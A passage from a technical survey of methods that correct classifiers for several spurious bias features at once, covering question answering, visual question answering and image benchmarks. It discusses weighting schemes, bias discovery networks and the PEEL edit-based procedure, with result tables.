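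For reinforcement learning, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) argues that minimising the maximum expected regret is necessary to prevent misgeneralisation under all possible distribution shifts. But every rule still needs the set $\mathcal{Q}$, and making it very broad does not help. If $\mathcal{Q}$ includes the shifted test data from both digit processes, following shape and following colour each have a worst-case accuracy of 10%, which is worse than the 50% from random guessing.

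### How tuning brings in knowledge of the test data

In published experiments, researchers supply some of the missing knowledge when they tune a method's settings. In their transfer study, for example, Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues tuned the strength of debiasing mostly on the target datasets' own development data. With BERT, both of their methods then beat ordinary training by 0.2 to 3.8 points on all ten targets outside MNLI. These results show that a helpful strength exists for each target, but not how to find it from SNLI alone.

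Results on HANS give a rough idea of how much such knowledge helps. HANS has no development set, so the 7.4-point gain from the debiased focal loss came from the default setting, $\gamma = 2$. Clark and colleagues had selected their model on the test set, so for a fair comparison Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues also tried five values of $\gamma$. The selected value, $\gamma = 3$, added another 2.7 points on HANS but lowered the MNLI score by 1.2 points.

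In *Not Eliminate but Aggregate*, Honda, Oka and colleagues (2024) regard this as a general weakness of methods that remove bias features. Such methods give up in-distribution accuracy for out-of-distribution accuracy, so in-distribution data cannot show which setting is best. Later methods can work without labels for the bias features in the training data, but they still need out-of-distribution data for tuning. Even when these validation data are separate from the test data, they come from the same distribution.

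When a dataset has several bias features, tuning can decide which one a method removes. On UrbanCars, for example, the number of epochs decided which one Just Train Twice removed. Lin and colleagues note that Just Train Twice relies on a small annotated validation set for tuning. Whoever chooses the annotations therefore influences which feature the model stops using.

### Are all correlations with single words spurious?

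A general rule about which correlations are spurious would make it unnecessary to choose which bias features to remove. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) propose one in *Competency Problems*. They argue that in a language understanding task, no single feature, such as a word, should carry information about the label on its own. "Amazing" occurs mostly in positive film reviews, but competent readers know that it can also occur in a negated or sarcastic sentence. Gardner and colleagues accept that the correlation helps classify reviews accurately, but they are concerned with whether a model understands how language expresses sentiment.

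Real datasets are far from this ideal. In Gardner and colleagues' model of biased data collection, a person draws examples from unbiased two-class data and rejects an example with probability $r$ if it contains a certain word and has a certain label. Of the collected examples that contain the word, a fraction $1/(2-r)$ then have the other label. For $r = 0.5$ this is 67%, however many examples the person collects.

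More data also make small deviations from an even split between labels easier to detect. SNLI has three labels, so an even split would give each about 33%. With a correction for testing 28,000 words, the significance test flags a word that occurs 100 times if about 57% of its examples share a label. For a word that occurs 10,000 times, about 36% is enough. The test flags many words, including "for" and "to", so correcting for all of them would involve far more features than the two or three in most experiments.

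Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replies that these correlations are of different kinds. If reviewers happen to like pizza, "pizza" predicts positive sentiment, but replacing it with "sushi" doesn't change the sentiment of a sentence, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" does.

Conversely, a word can affect the label without being correlated with it. Suppose every sentence combines "was" or "wasn't" with "great" or "disappointing". If writers use "wasn't" in 10% of both positive and negative sentences, negation is uninformative, but "great" occurs in 90% of positive sentences and 10% of negative ones. Both words become uninformative only if half of all sentences contain "wasn't", and even then changing either word reverses the sentiment. Eisenstein concludes that efforts to remove correlations should focus on features like "pizza", and that identifying them requires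 knowledge of the domain.

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, doubt that removing every correlation is possible or desirable. For example, if a training set labels "very good" and "not bad" as positive and "very bad" and "not good" as negative, each word is equally common under both labels. A model can still memorise the word pairs and then misread "not very good". Balancing the pairs as well would remove the only information a model could use to learn what "not" does. They also argue that people need default assumptions when the context leaves a question open. A reader normally assumes that someone who receives a gift is happy, although this is sometimes wrong.

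Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, test a distinction similar to Eisenstein's. They call a feature *necessary* if changing it would probably change the label, even though it does not determine the label alone. Word overlap and negation are necessary, while a planted "!!" is irrelevant. When they erased information about overlap from RoBERTa-large's internal representations, accuracy on non-entailment examples with high overlap fell sharply. Erasing information about "!!" had no significant effect.

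After debiasing with the product of experts, a simple classifier could extract overlap from the representations at least as easily as before. This fits the aim of breaking the learned link between overlap and one label while keeping the feature available.

Joshi and colleagues also found that RoBERTa-large correctly classified 93.6% of high-overlap non-entailment examples from MNLI, but only 56.2% of those in HANS. The HANS examples include constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as passives, so a low score on HANS may not be due to reliance on overlap alone.

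Under Gardner and colleagues' rule, someone with a bias model for every known feature of MNLI would use them all. This guards against any change in how single features relate to labels, much like the worst-case objective. Under Schwartz and Stanovsky's argument, that person would keep correlations that help when the input is ambiguous, which is closer to maximising average accuracy.

Under Eisenstein's criterion, it would be better to correct only for features that do not affect the label. Sentence length is a good candidate, since adding "and true is true" does not change whether a premise entails a hypothesis. Yet in Liu and colleagues' experiment, the length correction had the worst trade-off of the three. A good reason to call a feature spurious therefore does not guarantee that a particular bias model for it will help.

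### Information that can settle the choice

Known environments can reveal the core feature if the bias features vary between them. In the digit example, someone who knew the environments would see one feature match the label equally often in both and the other change. Lin and colleagues show that a recorded variable $Z$, such as the time or place of collection, can serve instead. Their method learns a function $\rho$ that uses $Z$ to divide the data into environments. It needs two conditions, where $H$ is conditional entropy, the uncertainty about the label that remains once the listed variables are known:

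$$H(Y \mid X_v, \rho(Z)) = H(Y \mid X_v) \ \text{ for every } \rho,$$

$$H(Y \mid X_s^k) - H(Y \mid X_s^k, \rho(Z)) \geq C > 0 \ \text{ for some } \rho.$$

The first condition is that no division of the data may add information about the label beyond what the core features $X_v$ provide. The second is that the relation between each bias feature $X_s^k$ and the label must change under at least one division. Lin and colleagues prove that, under some further assumptions, their method finds the core features if both conditions hold and fails if either is violated.

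The second condition gets harder to meet with each additional bias feature. For example, MNLI's ten genres would reveal the negation bias only if negation predicted contradiction better in some genres than in others. Its predictive strength may not differ, because crowd workers wrote hypotheses the same way for every genre.

Lin and colleagues tested the method on photographs of faces in which smiling was correlated with gender. Ordinary training had a worst-case accuracy of 47.6%. Their method scored the same with one recorded attribute, such as whether the person looked young, but 63.5% with four and 67.3% with seven. Invariant risk minimisation, with environments based on gender itself, reached 75.0%.

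Other kinds of information help in different ways:

- *Group labels* record the value of a bias feature for each training example. They let a method balance the data, but whoever supplies them has already decided which features to distrust.
- *Label-preserving edits* change one feature while the correct label stays the same. If recolouring a digit never changes its correct label, colour is not the core feature.
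- *Unlabelled test inputs* show which features occur in the test data and how often they point to the same label. They show, for instance, that HANS hypotheses contain no negation words.
- *Knowledge of the task* can identify the core feature directly.

Unlabelled test inputs alone may not show which features to remove. Shape and colour indicate the same label in 67.5% of the training digits. If they do so in only 30% of the test digits, there are two possible explanations. Either shape is core and colour now matches the label 10% of the time, or colour is core and shape now matches it about 21% of the time.

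Identifying the bias features in a set of images can require knowledge of the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* gives the example of Waterbirds. If the task were to classify the habitat instead of the bird, the background would be the core feature and the bird would be the bias feature.

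## Weighting each bias by its strength in the training data

Several methods decide how much to correct for each bias feature based on its strength, meaning how well it predicts the label in the training data. This strength can be measured even though the core features cannot be identified from the training data alone. One method corrects less for strong bias features, while others correct more.

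### Four bias models for question answering

Wu, Moosavi and colleagues (2020), in *Improving QA Generalization by Concurrent Modeling of Multiple Biases*, study extractive question answering, in which a model receives a question and a passage and marks where the answer starts and ends in the passage. The score is *exact match*, the percentage of marked answers that are identical to the reference answer. They trained four bias models:

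- *Question word* sees the passage but only a word such as "when" or "where" from the question.
- *Overlap* sees only the sentence of the passage that is most similar to the question.
- *Empty question* sees the passage and no question.
- *Shallow* is a small network of an older design, meant to catch simple patterns that the other three miss.

For each type of bias, they trained one model on each half of the data and used it to score the other half. On Natural Questions, which pairs search queries with Wikipedia passages, the overlap model answers 51.0% of the training questions correctly, the question-word model 47.5%, the shallow model 38.7% and the empty-question model 38.5%. At least one of the four is right on 64.8% of the questions, and all four are right on 23.2%.

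### From four bias models to one weight

The method also needs an ordinarily trained teacher, as confidence regularisation does. It then works in four steps.

1. Give example $x$ a weight $\beta_j(x)$ for each bias model $j$. If the model's top choice is correct, the weight is the probability it gave that choice. If the top choice is wrong, the weight is zero.
2. Give each bias model a scaling factor for the whole dataset, where EM is exact match:

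$$F_j = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{EM}(\text{bias model } j)}{\mathrm{EM}(\text{teacher})}.$$

3. Multiply the two and take the minimum over the bias models:

$$F(x) = \min_j F_j\,\beta_j(x).$$

4. Train the main model to match the teacher's probabilities, with a weaker signal where $F(x)$ is high. The *weighted loss* multiplies the example's loss by $1 - F(x)$. The other version is Utama and colleagues' confidence regularisation, with $F(x)$ in place of the single bias model's probability for the true label.

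Xiong and colleagues found that poor calibration of bias models damages debiasing. Here it affects only the example weights, because the scaling factor depends only on how often a bias model is right.

### Why a strong bias gets a weaker correction

If a bias model answers almost as many questions as the teacher, its factor is close to zero. Wu and colleagues made the factor smaller for stronger biases to preserve training data, because when most examples follow a bias feature, weakening all of them leaves the main model with little to learn from.

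The resulting correction is mild. The teacher scores 63.7% on the Natural Questions development set. If it scores about the same on the data used for the scaling factors, the factors are roughly 0.20 for overlap, 0.25 for the question word, 0.39 for the shallow model and 0.40 for the empty question. No example weight exceeds 1, so $F(x)$ cannot exceed 0.20, and the weighted loss reduces the weight of any example by at most a fifth.

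The scaling factor protects in-distribution accuracy by leaving the strongest bias feature almost untouched, but that feature may also do the most damage when it misleads. In the earlier example of Alavi's voting rule, the core feature was right 80% of the time and the two bias features 90% and 75%. Removing the 90% feature alone was enough to classify every group correctly. But the full model's in-distribution accuracy was 91.5%, so this feature's scaling factor would be $1 - 0.90/0.915$, or about 0.02. The minimum could not exceed that, so training would hardly change.

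### What the minimum does when bias models disagree

In the earlier inference example, the hypothesis "The senator did not thank the judge" contradicts its premise. The negation model gives contradiction a probability of 0.8, so its example weight is 0.8. The overlap model predicts entailment, so its example weight is zero. The minimum of the two scaled weights is therefore zero whatever the scaling factors are, and the example keeps its full weight in training. The averaged focal loss would reduce that weight to 0.30, and the product of example weights would reduce it to 0.18.

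The minimum also avoids double counting, because two copies of one bias model give the same result as one. However, adding a bias model can only lower the minimum or leave it unchanged, so a bias model that is rarely right would remove nearly all of the correction, including the part aimed at other features. An example that only some of the bias models solve also keeps its full weight, and the main model can still learn from it the bias features that those models use. About 42% of the examples in Natural Questions are of this kind.

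### Results on unseen datasets

Wu and colleagues trained BERT on Natural Questions and tested it on six datasets not used in training. They compared their method with the averaged focal loss of Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues and with confidence regularisation for a single bias. The table gives exact match in percent. Some figures come from adding the reported differences to the full method's scores.

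| Method | Natural Questions | Average of six unseen datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 63.66 | 33.99 |
| Averaged focal loss, four biases | 64.32 | 34.35 |
| Confidence regularisation, overlap only | 58.32 | 34.28 |
| Confidence regularisation, question word only | 61.07 | 35.55 |
| Confidence regularisation, shallow only | 60.84 | 35.49 |
| Confidence regularisation, empty question only | 62.71 | 35.96 |
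| Multi-bias confidence regularisation | 64.95 | 36.35 |
| The same without scaling factors | 64.38 | 35.01 |
| Multi-bias weighted loss | 64.90 | 35.71 |
| The same without scaling factors | 64.58 | 36.09 |
| The same without the teacher | 64.30 | 33.76 |

The full method with confidence regularisation gains 2.4 points on the unseen datasets, compared with 0.4 for the averaged focal loss. Correcting for overlap alone, the least successful of the four choices, gains 0.3 points. Correcting for the empty question alone gains 2.0 points, most of what the full method achieves.

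The single-bias runs support the reason for the scaling factor. Correcting for overlap, the strongest bias, lowers the score on Natural Questions by 5.3 points, while correcting for the empty question, the weakest, lowers it by 1.0. But these runs use no scaling factor, so they apply a much stronger correction to many more examples than the full method does. The full method's advantage may come as much from its milder correction as from its use of four biases.

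The ablation results for the scaling factor are mixed. Removing it lowers the score on the unseen datasets by 1.3 points with confidence regularisation, but raises it by 0.4 with the weighted loss. With the weighted loss, the teacher matters more than the scaling factor. Without the teacher, the main model learns from the correct answers alone and scores slightly lower on the unseen datasets than a model trained in the ordinary way. Learning from a teacher's probabilities can help even without debiasing, and Wu and colleagues do not report a run with a teacher but no bias weights.

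The gains are also largest after training on Natural Questions. With confidence regularisation, the average gain on the unseen datasets is 0.8 points after training on TriviaQA or SQuAD and 0.4 after HotpotQA. When the model is trained on five datasets together, the average rises from 44.1% to 45.2%. The averaged focal loss does about as well in that setting when measured by F1, which gives partial credit for answers that overlap with the reference.

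### Two conditions under which the method fails

Wu and colleagues expected no benefit if the training data contain few biased examples. They tested this on NewsQA, where all four bias models are right on only 1% of the examples. Confidence regularisation lowered the average on the unseen datasets by 0.1 points, and the weighted loss raised it by 0.5. Such a small effect is almost inevitable under the minimum rule, which leaves about 99% of the examples alone.

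They also expected no benefit if the test data share the training biases. Their example is RelationExtraction, where the overlap model trained on Natural Questions scores 57.6%, compared with 15% to 26% on the other five unseen datasets. RelationExtraction passages average 30 tokens, so the sentence most similar to the question is probably often the whole passage. After training on Natural Questions, the full method raised the RelationExtraction score by 0.3 points with confidence regularisation and lowered it by 0.7 points with the weighted loss. After training on five datasets, both versions lowered the score.

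Shared biases do not explain every loss. With five training datasets, confidence regularisation also lowered the score on DROP by 1.2 points and on RACE by 1.0, although the bias models answer few of the questions in either dataset.

### Greedy fusion

*Greedy fusion* fits the bias models one after another, so that each learns what the earlier ones missed. *Greedy Gradient Ensemble for Robust Visual Question Answering* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2021) applies it to questions about images. The first bias model records only how often each answer occurs in the training data for a given type of question, such as "what color". The second takes the question as input, but not the image.

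1. Take the first bias model's score for each answer and compute the negative gradient of the loss with respect to these scores. For the correct answer, this is large if the model gave it a low probability and near zero if the model was already confident.
2. Train the second bias model with these gradients as its target labels.
3. Add the two bias models' scores, compute the gradient again, and use it as the target for the main model.

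Steps 2 and 3 repeat for every batch of training data. At test time, the main model works alone.

Training the bias models in sequence should reduce double counting. If the second model relies on the same feature as the first, its targets are already small wherever that feature gives the right answer, so it has less to learn. In a product of two separately trained models, both would contribute in full.

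This first version often overcorrected. *General Greedy De-bias Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2021) gives two reasons. When the bias models confidently solve a large group of examples, the main model gets almost no training on that group. And when some answers are much more common than others, the main model learns to avoid the common ones, reversing the original bias.

Their remedy is easiest to see for a single correct label. Let $\sigma_y$ be the probability that the combined bias models give it, and $p_y$ the main model's probability. After they set the negative targets to zero, the main model's loss is

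$$L = -(1 - \sigma_y)\log p_y.$$

This is ordinary example reweighting with the fused bias models in place of a single one. It corrects more for a strong bias, the opposite of Wu and colleagues' choice. The new version adds a factor that grows during training:

$$L = -(1 - \lambda_t\,\sigma_y)\log p_y, \qquad \lambda_t = \sin\!\left(\frac{\pi t}{2T}\right),$$

where $t$ is the current point in training and $T$ is the end. Han and colleagues call this *curriculum regularisation*, after the practice of moving from easy examples to hard ones. If $\sigma_y$ is 0.8, the example's weight is 1 at the start, 0.43 halfway through and 0.2 at the end.

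The factor $\lambda$ was tested on handwritten digits whose background colour matched the digit in 99.9% of the training images. On test images with random colours, accuracy was 16.2% with ordinary training and 71.3% with $\lambda$ fixed at 1, but in-distribution accuracy fell from 99.9% to 91.4%. Fixing $\lambda$ at 0.95 restored in-distribution accuracy but lowered accuracy on random colours to 63.4%. Increasing $\lambda$ gradually nearly matched the best accuracy on both, with 70.2% on random colours and 99.6% in-distribution.

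### One bias model or two

Han and colleagues trained on two datasets of questions about images. VQA v2 has similar training and test data. VQA-CP rearranges the data so that the frequency of each answer to a given question type differs between training and test. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Bias models | VQA-CP, greedy | VQA-CP, with curriculum | VQA v2, greedy | VQA v2, with curriculum |
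|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.9 | 39.9 | 63.8 | 63.8 |
| Answer frequencies | 48.3 | 50.9 | 62.8 | 62.2 |
| Question only | 43.7 | 55.8 | 61.2 | 62.5 |
| Both | 57.1 | 59.6 | 59.3 | 63.1 |

Using both bias models gives higher accuracy on VQA-CP than using either one alone. Adding the outputs of both bias models to those of the main model, much as the joint product does, gave only 35.5%, lower than with no correction. The curriculum also reduces the loss of accuracy on VQA v2, though the last figure in the table somewhat overstates this benefit. Over four runs on VQA v2, the version with both bias models and the curriculum averaged 62.2%, 1.4 points below ordinary training.

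VQA-CP suits this method unusually well, because the first bias model captures exactly what the dataset's makers changed. A model can also score well on the dataset by reversing the bias. Han and colleagues used Clark and colleagues' learned mixin, with its extra penalty, to train a main model that received the image but not the question. It scored 43.7%, higher than an ordinary model given both. They attribute this mainly to the penalty on common training answers.

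Adding a second bias model helped less consistently on GQA-OOD, which divides the test questions of an older dataset, GQA, into those with common answers and those with rare ones. The models train on GQA's balanced training set, so the bias features are weaker. Han and colleagues added the question-only model to four versions that already corrected for answer frequencies. The average accuracy over common and rare answers rose in two versions, in one case from 47.3% to 48.3%, and fell in the other two, in one case from 48.0% to 47.0%.

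Greedy fusion also fails when every training example follows the bias feature, because all the weights then approach zero. Han and colleagues suggest choosing $\lambda$ according to how biased a dataset is, but leave estimating this to future work.

### Later weighting schemes

*Bias In, Bias Out?* (2026) also corrects more for a stronger bias. If a fraction $\rho$ of the training examples follow the bias feature, the scheme weights them in proportion to $1/\rho$ and the others in proportion to $1/(1-\rho)$. It sets the constants of proportionality so that all weights are equal when the data are unbiased. With two classes, an example that contradicts the bias counts 3 times as much as one that follows it when $\rho$ is 75%, and 19 times as much when $\rho$ is 95%. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) divides each example's weight by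 a power of a hypothesis-only model's confidence, and has no dataset-level factor.

*Partition-and-Debias* (Li, Vo and Nakayama, 2023) learns the weights rather than computing them from a formula. It attaches four classifiers at different depths of an image network and uses the training data to train a gate that sets how much each one counts. On digit images with seven bias features, each matching the label 95% of the time, accuracy rose from 53.9% with ordinary training to 70.4%. Replacing the gate with a plain average lowered accuracy by 2.6 points. But the best single classifier, the third, scored 70.7% alone, so the learned weights did not improve on it. The method needs some training examples that do not follow the biases.

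### Can training strength replace knowledge of the test data?

The strength of a bias in the training data indicates reasonably well how many examples a correction would weaken. It is a poor guide to how much the correction would help, because that depends on how often the feature misleads the model at test time. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, the overlap model answers 51% of the training questions but between 15% and 58% of the questions in the six unseen datasets, so a single weight based on the training figure cannot suit all six.

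The two main methods adjust for strong biases in opposite directions, which reflects different expectations about the test data. Correcting less for a strong bias makes sense if the feature will remain mostly reliable, and correcting more makes sense if its correlation with the label may reverse, as on VQA-CP. The strength of a bias in the training data is not enough to determine which expectation is right, for the reasons given in the previous section.

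Better scores on unseen datasets do not necessarily mean that a model relies less on bias features. Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues (2023), in *Think Twice*, measured reliance by splitting the SQuAD evaluation questions according to a bias feature and comparing exact match on the two parts. Confidence regularisation aimed at one feature, the distance between the answer and the nearest question word, raised the average F1 on three other datasets by 2.8 points but widened the gap between the two parts of SQuAD by 1.1 points. A model trained on TriviaQA also had larger gaps than one trained on SQuAD for every bias feature identified in SQuAD. Question-answering datasets therefore seem to share bias features, and some of the gains on Wu and colleagues' unseen datasets could come from relying on them.

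Tests built to expose a bias avoid this problem, and the gains on them have been small. In *Enhancing the QA Model through a Multi-domain Debiasing Framework*, Wang and Lee (2026) used Wu and colleagues' framework and bias weights to train ELECTRA-small, a compact language model. On two versions of SQuAD with misleading sentences added to the passages, exact match rose by 0.6 to 0.7 points with one training dataset and by about 2 points with five. In a sample of 100 errors from the model trained without debiasing, 61 came from matching words between question and passage, and the debiased model fixed 4 of those 61.

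## Finding and selecting the bias features to remove

Wu and colleagues could weight four bias models because they already knew which four features to model. A method has to find the bias features itself if no one has listed them, and choose among them if the list is long.

### Treating what a model learns first as the bias

Many methods that start without a list assume that a network learns bias features before the core feature. One of them is Learning from Failure, which appeared in the UrbanCars and coloured-digit experiments. Lee, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing*, describe how its two networks learn. The bias model minimises

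$$L = \frac{1 - b_y^{\,q}}{q},$$

where $b_y$ is the probability it gives the true label and $q$ is a positive constant. The gradient of this loss is the ordinary gradient multiplied by $b_y^{\,q}$. With $q = 0.7$, an example keeps 93% of its gradient if $b_y$ is 0.9 but only 20% if $b_y$ is 0.1. The bias model therefore learns mostly from examples it already gets right. The main model weights each example by

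$$w = \frac{\log b_y}{\log b_y + \log p_y}.$$

If the main model gives the true label a probability of 0.5, the weight is 0.13 when $b_y$ is 0.9 and 0.77 when $b_y$ is 0.1.

This works badly when one bias feature is stronger than another. Li, Hoogs and Xu (2022), in *Discover and Mitigate Unknown Biases with Debiasing Alternate Networks*, built Multi-Color MNIST to show this. It contains handwritten digits on a background with one colour on the left and another on the right. In the training data, the left colour matches the digit in 99% of images and the right colour in 95%. In the test data, each colour matches the digit in half of the images. The table gives accuracy in percent for the four flip groups. The last two methods are explained below.

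| Method | Neither colour misleading | Only right misleading | Only left misleading | Both misleading | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 100.0 | 97.1 | 27.5 | 5.2 | 57.4 |
| Learning from Failure | 99.6 | 4.7 | 98.6 | 5.1 | 52.0 |
| Environment inference | 100.0 | 97.2 | 70.8 | 10.9 | 69.7 |
| DebiAN | 100.0 | 95.6 | 76.5 | 16.0 | 72.0 |
| ECS+GA | 100.0 | 89.7 | 96.1 | 24.3 | 77.5 |

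Learning from Failure made the classifier rely on the right colour instead of the left one. Li and colleagues checked what the method's bias model had learned by using it to predict whether each colour matched the digit. Its predictions were correct 100% of the time for the left colour and 50% of the time, no better than chance, for the right colour.

The bias model fails on the 1% of images with a misleading colour on the left, so those images get high weights. If the two colours are independent given the digit, the colour on the right still matches the digit in 95% of those images. A main model that learns mostly from them can therefore do well by relying on that colour.

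### Looking for the main model's current failures

DebiAN, the method that Li, Hoogs and Xu propose, replaces the bias model with a *discoverer*, a network that looks for groups on which the main model performs unequally. For images of one class, the discoverer gives each image $i$ a probability $d_i$ of belonging to the first of two groups. If $p_i$ is the main model's probability for the true class, its averages in the two groups are

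$$\bar P_1 = \frac{\sum_i d_i\,p_i}{\sum_i d_i}, \qquad \bar P_0 = \frac{\sum_i (1-d_i)\,p_i}{\sum_i (1-d_i)}.$$

The discoverer minimises $-\log|\bar P_1 - \bar P_0|$ to make the difference between the two groups' averages as large as possible. A second term penalises putting nearly all the images in one group. The main model's training loss then weights each image by 1 plus its probability of belonging to the group with the lower average. The two networks are trained alternately, so once the main model relies less on one feature, the discoverer can find another.

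Early in training, the discoverer was right about 60% to 70% of the time for both colours. Its accuracy later fell to 50%, which Li and colleagues attribute to the main model having unlearned both biases. But the results in the table contradict this, because the finished model is correct on 76.5% of images when only the left colour misleads and on 16.0% when both do, so it still relies heavily on the right colour. The discoverer's failure to find more biases is therefore weak evidence that the main model has none left.

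The correction is also mild, because no image can have more than twice the weight of another. Even if the discoverer perfectly separated the images with a misleading left colour from the rest, that colour would still match the digit in about 98% of the weighted data.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Delving into Identify-Emphasize Paradigm for Combating Unknown Bias*, proposed ECS+GA, which has a stronger correction. Its first stage scores how likely each image is to contradict a bias:

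1. Train two bias models that differ only in their initial weights.
2. If both give an image's true label a probability above a threshold, both learn from the image. If neither does, both skip it.
3. If only one does, that model takes a step to unlearn the image, because it may have memorised it.
4. Average the two models' probabilities for the true label over many points in training, and subtract the result from 1. Images that score at least 0.8 count as contradicting the bias.

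The second stage keeps the two kinds of images in balance while the main model trains. In each batch, it multiplies the loss on the images that follow the bias by

$$r = \frac{\sum_{\text{contradict}} (1 - p_y)}{\gamma \sum_{\text{follow}} (1 - p_y)},$$

where $\gamma$ is a constant near 1. Suppose that 250 images follow the bias and have a $p_y$ of 0.9, while 6 contradict it and have a $p_y$ of 0.2. The sums are 25 and 4.8, so with $\gamma = 1$ the weight on the 250 images is 0.19. Both kinds then push equally hard on the main model, however rare the second kind is.

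ECS+GA has the best average on Multi-Color MNIST, although it sorts images into only two kinds and does not distinguish the colours. On images where only the right colour misleads, it scores 7.4 points lower than ordinary training. When both colours mislead, it scores 24.3%. Ordinary training on digits with a single uninformative colour reached 97.8%, so the digits themselves are not hard to classify. Finding two bias features is therefore much easier than removing the model's reliance on both. The *MiMu* experiments on transformers are consistent with this, since the method worked less well against combined bias features than against single ones.

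### How far discovery works on real images

Unlike a patch of colour, a real bias feature can also involve several visual cues. Lee and colleagues trained bias models with different initial weights on photographs of faces, with gender as the bias. One model relied mainly on the lips and another on the hairstyle. To cover more of these cues, Lee and colleagues used a vote among several briefly trained bias models to identify images that contradict the bias, discarded those images, and trained the final bias model on the rest. This should make the final model more biased, but a feature that most of the voting models miss would still go uncorrected.

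On a version of the CelebA face photographs in which hair colour correlates with gender, ECS found only half of the images that contradict the bias, and 79% of the images it flagged did contradict it. The reported accuracies can also depend on knowing when to stop training, which requires unbiased test data. Learning from Failure averaged 84.4% over the groups at its best epoch but 61.0% at its last, while ordinary training fell from 77.4% to 71.0%. ECS+GA fell only from 89.5% to 87.4%.

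DebiAN's results on scene photographs are closer to the case of an unknown test distribution. Li, Hoogs and Xu used no labels for bias features, trained on the Places collection and tested on a different one, LSUN. Ordinary training scored 79.3%, DebiAN 80.0% and Learning from Failure 71.1%. A method that looks for unknown biases can therefore score about 8 points lower than ordinary training on new data.

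The discoverer split bedroom photographs by the size of the bed and restaurant photographs by whether they were taken outdoors. A person still has to decide whether such a split reveals a bias feature or just harder images. ECS+GA cannot distinguish the two either. On digits with no colour bias, it tends to treat hard images as contradicting a bias, and accuracy fell from 97.8% to 96.8%.

### Choosing a sufficient subset

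It may be unnecessary to remove every candidate feature. As Alavi notes, Zheng and Makar (2022) showed in *Causally Motivated Multi-shortcut Identification and Removal* that removing a sufficient set of bias features is enough. In Alavi's voting model, a set is sufficient when the core feature's weight exceeds the combined weight of the bias features that remain.

One of Alavi's simulations has a core feature that is right 95% of the time, which gives it a weight of 2.94. It also has five bias features with weights of 2.5, 1.5, 1.0, 0.6 and 0.4, which add up to 6.0. Covering the strongest bias feature leaves 3.5, which can still outweigh the core feature. Covering the two strongest leaves 2.0, so the classifier follows the core feature on every input, and covering the other three changes no prediction.

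This rule requires knowing which feature is core and how strong it is, which the training data alone do not show. Alavi's procedure gets this information from edits that change one feature of an input but not its correct label.

### The PEEL procedure

PEEL stands for Propose, Edit, Evaluate, Learn:

1. Draw up a list of candidate edits, such as replacing the background or removing a watermark. Apply them to held-out inputs, and let an automatic validator reject any that seem to change the correct label.
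2. Measure how much each kind of edit changes the difference between the model's class scores. Keep those that change it significantly more than *null edits*, such as mirroring the image, which should not matter.
3. Audit 50 accepted edits of each remaining kind. Compute an upper confidence bound on the share that changed the correct label, and drop the kind if the bound exceeds 15%. With no bad edits among the 50 the bound is 5.8%, and four bad edits are enough to fail.
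4. Retrain the model with edited inputs, adding a term that penalises it for giving different predictions before and after an edit.
5. Repeat with the new model until no further kind of edit passes.

In the voting model, an edit that randomises a feature changes the scores in proportion to that feature's weight. Step 2 therefore ranks the bias features by how much the model relies on them, and features that are already covered no longer show up in the ranking.

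Stopping when no single edit changes a prediction can miss biases that change predictions only in combination. Suppose that the core feature has a weight of 1, two bias features have weights of 0.8 each, and all three agree throughout the training data. The score for the right label is then 2.6. Reversing either bias feature lowers the score to 1.0, so the prediction stays right, but reversing both lowers it to −0.6 and makes the prediction wrong.

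In Alavi's experiment with eight planted bias features, randomising any one of them changed at most 1.3% of the ordinary model's predictions. A version of PEEL that counted changed predictions found no bias feature in three of five runs. The version that measured scores found all eight in every run and raised worst-group accuracy from 0% to 71.2%.

### Finding candidate edits automatically

PEEL still needs someone to list the bias features. A second version, MD-PEEL, derives the list from the model's mistakes. For each class, it compares held-out images that the model gets wrong or barely right with the training images that the model classifies most confidently. One model captions the images, another scores which concepts are more common in one set than the other, and a language model turns the differences into hypotheses, such as that the confidently classified images show forest more often.

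To test a hypothesis, MD-PEEL removes the suspected feature from confident images and adds it to difficult ones. Alavi made these edits in two ways. In the first, the language model matched each hypothesis to one of the exact operations used to build the benchmark, such as swapping the background. In the second, an image generator made the edits.

The statistical test contributed little to the selection. On the three datasets with exact edits, it rejected none of the 89 first-round hypotheses it could be applied to. With slight changes in brightness or blur as null edits, it also confirmed 10 of 30 placebos, such as exchanging one background for another of the same type. Using placebos as the null edits eliminated these false confirmations. Most of the useful filtering came from dropping hypotheses for which the language model found no exact operation.

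### Results on image benchmarks

Alavi compared PEEL with three methods that use group labels. Two of them, Group DRO and Just Train Twice (JTT), are the reweighting methods from the UrbanCars experiments, though here JTT uses group labels only to choose the best epoch. The third, *deep feature reweighting* (DFR), trains a network normally and then retrains only its last layer, on validation data with equal numbers of examples from each group. ShortcutProbe also retrains the last layer, but it needs only class labels.

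The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent. In this version of Waterbirds, the background and the watermark are both bias features. The CelebA task is to recognise blond hair, with gender as the bias feature, and the Spawrious task is to identify a dog's breed despite misleading surroundings. A dash means that no exact edits exist or that Alavi did not run the method.

| Method | Group labels | Waterbirds, two features | UrbanCars | CelebA | Spawrious, harder split |
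|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | no | 66.5 | 20.0 | 44.8 | 34.1 |
| PEEL, exact edits from a list | no | 98.2 | 94.1 | – | – |
| MD-PEEL, exact edits | no | 98.0 | 94.1 | – | – |
| MD-PEEL, generated edits | no | 78.9 | 72.0 | 42.8 | 46.5 |
| ShortcutProbe | no | – | 88.5 | 82.4 | 32.7 |
| Group DRO | yes | 85.6 | 80.5 | 87.6 | 40.2 |
| JTT | yes | 83.1 | 71.2 | 49.8 | 26.6 |
| DFR | yes | 89.6 | 86.9 | 89.9 | 44.1 |

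On UrbanCars, exact edits raise worst-group accuracy from 20.0% to 94.1%. They nearly close the background, object and combined gaps, while JTT narrows the background gap but widens the object gap. However, exact edits are the same operations that were used to build the benchmark, so supplying them requires already knowing the bias features. The 72.0% result is therefore a better guide to what can be achieved when the features must be discovered than the 94.1%, which assumes that all of them are covered.

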